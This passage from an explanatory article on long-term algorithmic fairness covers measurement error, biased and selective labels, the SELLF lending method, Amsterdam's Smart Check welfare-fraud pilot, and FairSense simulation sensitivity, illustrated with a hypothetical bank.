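The two parity rules have cutoffs below the scores that the error affects, so the same people get loans as before. Equal opportunity was slightly worse for A than the unconstrained rule without the error, but it is better with the error.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version. If the error lowers the share of A above every cut-off, the bank selects fewer members of A than it would with accurate scores, both under the unconstrained rule and under demographic parity. The same holds for equal opportunity if the error also lowers the estimated true positive rate. Because the unconstrained rule then benefits A less, a parity rule can improve on it more easily. In the example, any selection rate between 5% and 42.5% is better for A than the unconstrained rule, compared with 10% to 32.5% when the scores are accurate.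 Demographic parity still lowers A's average, because the bank lends to far more than 42.5% of the group.

A score can also overrate a group, as the 2003 credit scores did for Black people on average. If the invented bank mistook half of A's third band for top-band borrowers, it would make loans that hurt people even under the unconstrained rule, and A's average gain would fall to 3.75 points. Someone who defends parity as a correction for measurement error therefore has to show whether the score underrates or overrates the group. The group's average error may not be enough to show this, because a lender can overrate most of a group and still underrate its members who have rarely borrowed.

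### Labels that record a biased opinion

Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to detect because researchers use those outcomes to judge the model. Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan argued in 2019 that some of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from testing models against biased labels.

In the earlier hiring example, with 100 employees in each group, managers give good ratings to all 60 good workers in B but to only 30 of the 60 in A. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly looks 100% accurate, but it misjudges 30 of the 200 people, so its true accuracy is 85%. Under demographic parity, the firm has to select 30 more people from A, all of whom the managers rated badly.

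| Model | Accuracy measured against the ratings | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 85% |
| Parity, and the extra 30 are the overlooked good workers | 85% | 100% |
| Parity, with the extra 30 drawn by lot | 85% | 83% |

Measured accuracy falls by the same amount in both parity cases. True accuracy rises only if more than half of the extra 30 are good workers, so the model needs some information that the managers' bias has not distorted.

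The firm's records would look the same if the managers were right and only 30 people in A did good work. Parity would then lower true accuracy to 85%. The firm needs outside evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as sales figures or a second rating by someone who does not know the employee's group. The favourable case occurred in some of the projects cited in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*.

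### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even accurate lending records are incomplete, because a lender can observe repayment only for the people it lends to. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

The invented bank can see that 9 of every 100 members of A borrowed and repaid, as did 54 of every 100 members of B. It cannot see that another 43.5 in A and 25 in B would have repaid, because it refused them. If it calculates true positive rates from its borrowers alone, it gets 100% for both groups (9 out of 9 and 54 out of 54), although the real rates are 17.1% for A and 68.4% for B. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that any lender that measures equal opportunity only among the people it accepted will find no gap between groups.

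The obvious remedy is to train a second model that predicts whether refused people would have repaid. But errors in those predictions can hide a gap too. For base rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that:

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ × ε₁ − r₀ × ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people, and the subscripts stand for the two groups. Suppose the model overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points among refused applicants in both groups. The hypothetical bank refuses 90% of A and 40% of B, so A's estimated base rate is 9 points too high and B's is 4 points too high. The estimated gap between the base rates is therefore 21.5 points instead of the true 26.5.

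A model that underestimates how many refused applicants would have repaid can make the bank appear to satisfy equal opportunity, even though it has made no extra loans. If the model predicted that about 4 of the 90 refused people in A would have repaid, instead of 43.5, A's estimated true positive rate would be 68%, the same as B's.

### Learning about refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method called SELLF, which trains a lending policy by reinforcement learning while limiting this kind of error. To keep the true gap in base rates below 5 points, for example, it is enough to keep the estimated gap below 2.5 points and the part due to prediction error below another 2.5. The training repeats these steps:

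1. The policy gives each applicant a probability of acceptance, and the lender accepts or refuses them at random with that probability.
2. The prediction model learns from the people the lender accepted. Those who resemble refused applicants count for more.
3. The policy loses reward if the estimated gap between groups is larger than half the tolerance.
4. It also loses reward if the people it accepts differ too much from the people it refuses, because predictions about the refused are then unreliable.

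The weights in step 2 use the chance that at least one policy so far would have accepted the person. If three successive policies each accept a certain kind of applicant 5% of the time, that chance is about 14%. Each acceptance then counts about seven times, instead of 20 times with one policy, so a few lucky or unlucky borrowers have less influence on the result.

The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations that start from real data: lending with the credit scores, bail with the COMPAS records, and places on a course that prepares students for Brazil's national school exam. For lending they measured the gap in true positive rates, for bail the gap in the accuracy of decisions, and for the course the gap in the share of people able to pass the exam. They aimed to keep each gap to at most 5 points. An "oracle" version of a rival method had access to everyone's outcome, which no real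 lender has.

| Method | Lending gap | Lender's gain on 1,000 units | Bail gap | Course gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 38 points | 625 | 9 points | 15 points |
| Three fairness methods that see only accepted people | 30–41 | 627–630 | 6–13 | 14–18 |
| Oracle | 5 | 157 | 8 | 12 |
| SELLF | 3 | 246 | 5 | 12 |

In lending, the three ordinary fairness methods did little better than the one that ignored fairness, and one of them did slightly worse. They tried to close a gap that always looks like zero among accepted people. SELLF closed most of the real gap but gave up about 60% of the lender's gain. The paper's text gives SELLF's remaining gap as 5 points, the same as the oracle's. No method reached the target for the exam course, where students' chances depended mostly on where they started.

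These results are good evidence that a lender cannot ignore selective labels, but weaker evidence that SELLF would work at a real bank, because the researchers chose how people respond to each decision. The theory also requires that everyone the lender might refuse had some chance of being accepted earlier. When the researchers dropped this requirement and refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, the lending gap was still only about 5 points.

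### What random approvals cost

Lenders can learn about refused applicants by making trial loans, but these loans can harm the people who receive them. At the invented bank, a randomly chosen refused applicant in A has a 48% chance of repaying, and a loan would lower their credit score by about 41 points on average. To estimate the repayment rate in A's lowest band to within five percentage points, the bank would need about 370 trial loans. About 220 of those borrowers would default and lose 150 points each, while the knowledge would mainly benefit later applicants. More of the harm would fall on A than on B, because the bank refuses more of A's members and knows less about them.

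Refusing to experiment also does harm, because the bank keeps turning away people who would have repaid and never finds out. The bank can reduce the harm from experimenting by starting just below its cut-off, in A's second band, where loans help the average borrower. Telling applicants their chance of repaying would let them decide for themselves whether to borrow. Smaller loans do less damage, though they reveal less about how people would cope with large ones. If the bank did not report defaults on trial loans to credit bureaus, it would protect the borrowers but could not learn how reporting affects them.

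Future effects are even harder to observe than repayment, because the bank never sees what would have happened to a borrower without the loan. Random approvals also help with this, because they leave a comparison group of similar people who were refused. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a policy to learn from it may not be feasible when the stakes are high, and they leave a version that learns from old records to future work.

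### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a fairness criterion before use and again on live cases, which few public bodies have done. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so being selected was a burden. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

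Amsterdam's team trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data. The city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

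The city had to choose among criteria that disagreed. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

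The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure also avoids part of the selective-labels problem, since it requires outcomes only for people the model flags.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. Human caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly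 flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the others. After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between parents and non-parents grew, and so did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

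Some people did not accept this as a reason to go ahead. The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients and other residents, had called for the project to stop in March 2022. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that evening out errors by nationality would not protect smaller groups such as migrant women.

### What happened in live use

The city ran almost 1,600 applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the disparities had returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one uncovered a problem barely changed.

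The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists could not check individual cases because they worked from totals the city calculated for them. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

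The sample may have been too small for the city to reach a conclusion about bias. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women. The gap of 3.6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so it could be due to chance. With fewer wrongful flags, the estimate would be even less certain.

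Lighthouse Reports suggests that there were too many investigations because the cut-off was too low, since flagged cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the cut-off could have corrected that. The reversal of the disparities is harder to explain, and nobody has shown whether the reweighing overcorrected, the applicants had changed or the investigators applied the label differently.

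Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. It went back to using caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

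A model can therefore meet a criterion in testing and miss it in use. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's static test was still useful because it revealed a problem within months. But the pilot does not show whether equalising wrongful flags is good for people in the long run. The published accounts report no follow-up of applicants' later debts, health or income, even though the project was meant to keep people out of debt.

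### How far to trust simulated futures

Few organisations follow people for years, so researchers often simulate long-term effects instead. *FairSense* tests which assumptions matter most to such a simulation. It runs the simulation several times under each of many combinations of settings, then uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each setting.

For lending, its developers tried 768 combinations and measured how far the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants rose above its starting level.

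| Setting | Share of the variation it explains |
|---|---|
| Whether the lender maximises profit or follows equal opportunity | 77% |
| How much a default costs the lender | 9% |
| Interaction between those two | 9% |
| How far a default lowers a credit score | 1% |

The size of the harm a default does to borrowers has little influence on the gap in approvals, but in the invented population it determined whether equal opportunity raised or lowered A's average. The ranking covers only influence on the gap, so a regulator who relied on it could wrongly dismiss an assumption that decides whether the loans do people any good.

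The method also tests only the assumptions that its users vary. The lending study varied the size of score changes but not, for example, whether people stop applying after a refusal. The results of the Eutopia simulation depended on that behavior.

In its simulation of predictive policing, *FairSense* found that the most important setting was the share of crimes the police discover outside the areas they patrol most. It explained 69% of the variation. The labels are selective here too, because police record few crimes in districts they rarely visit, and the model then sends them elsewhere.

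The developers did not check their simulations against real events. They point out that a full check would require running every version of a system on real people, which would be ethically questionable. Trying more assumptions takes little time. A sample of 135 lending combinations ran in 24 minutes and gave almost the same ranking as all 768. But finding out which assumptions are true requires data from actual borrowers, and the developers suggest monitoring a system after launch to see whether people respond as the simulation predicted.

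### When each kind of rule goes wrong

A badly wrong welfare forecast can lead to much worse decisions than a parity rule. Suppose a borrower loses 150 points by defaulting, but the invented bank misjudges this figure when it chooses the selection rate it thinks best for A.

| Points the bank thinks a default costs | A's selection rate | A's true average change | The same, if the bank may give up at most 5% of its profit |
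|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | −31.9 | +6.4 |
| 100 | 40% | +4.1 | +6.4 |
| 150 | 20% | +7.1 | +7.1 |
| 300 | 10% | +5.25 | +5.25 |

Group A gets +4.1 under equal opportunity and −7.9 under demographic parity, whatever the bank believes about defaults. Lending on a moderately wrong forecast of defaults does at least as well for the group as either criterion, but lending on a very optimistic one leaves the group far worse off than either.

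An auditor can detect a gap in selection rates within weeks. Detecting a wrong forecast takes longer because borrowers must first have time to default, and proving the error may require a comparison group. But any harm that demographic parity does to borrowers takes just as long to discover.

Liu and colleagues' version of the welfare rule limits how much profit the bank can give up, which makes it much less dangerous to overestimate how much loans help borrowers. The bank loses money on the loans that hurt borrowers, so it reaches the limit before it has made many of them. This protection disappears with a high-fee lender that profits even when borrowers are likely to default. Harmful loans then use up none of the profit allowance, so the lender would have a reason to stop only if it accurately estimated their effect on borrowers.
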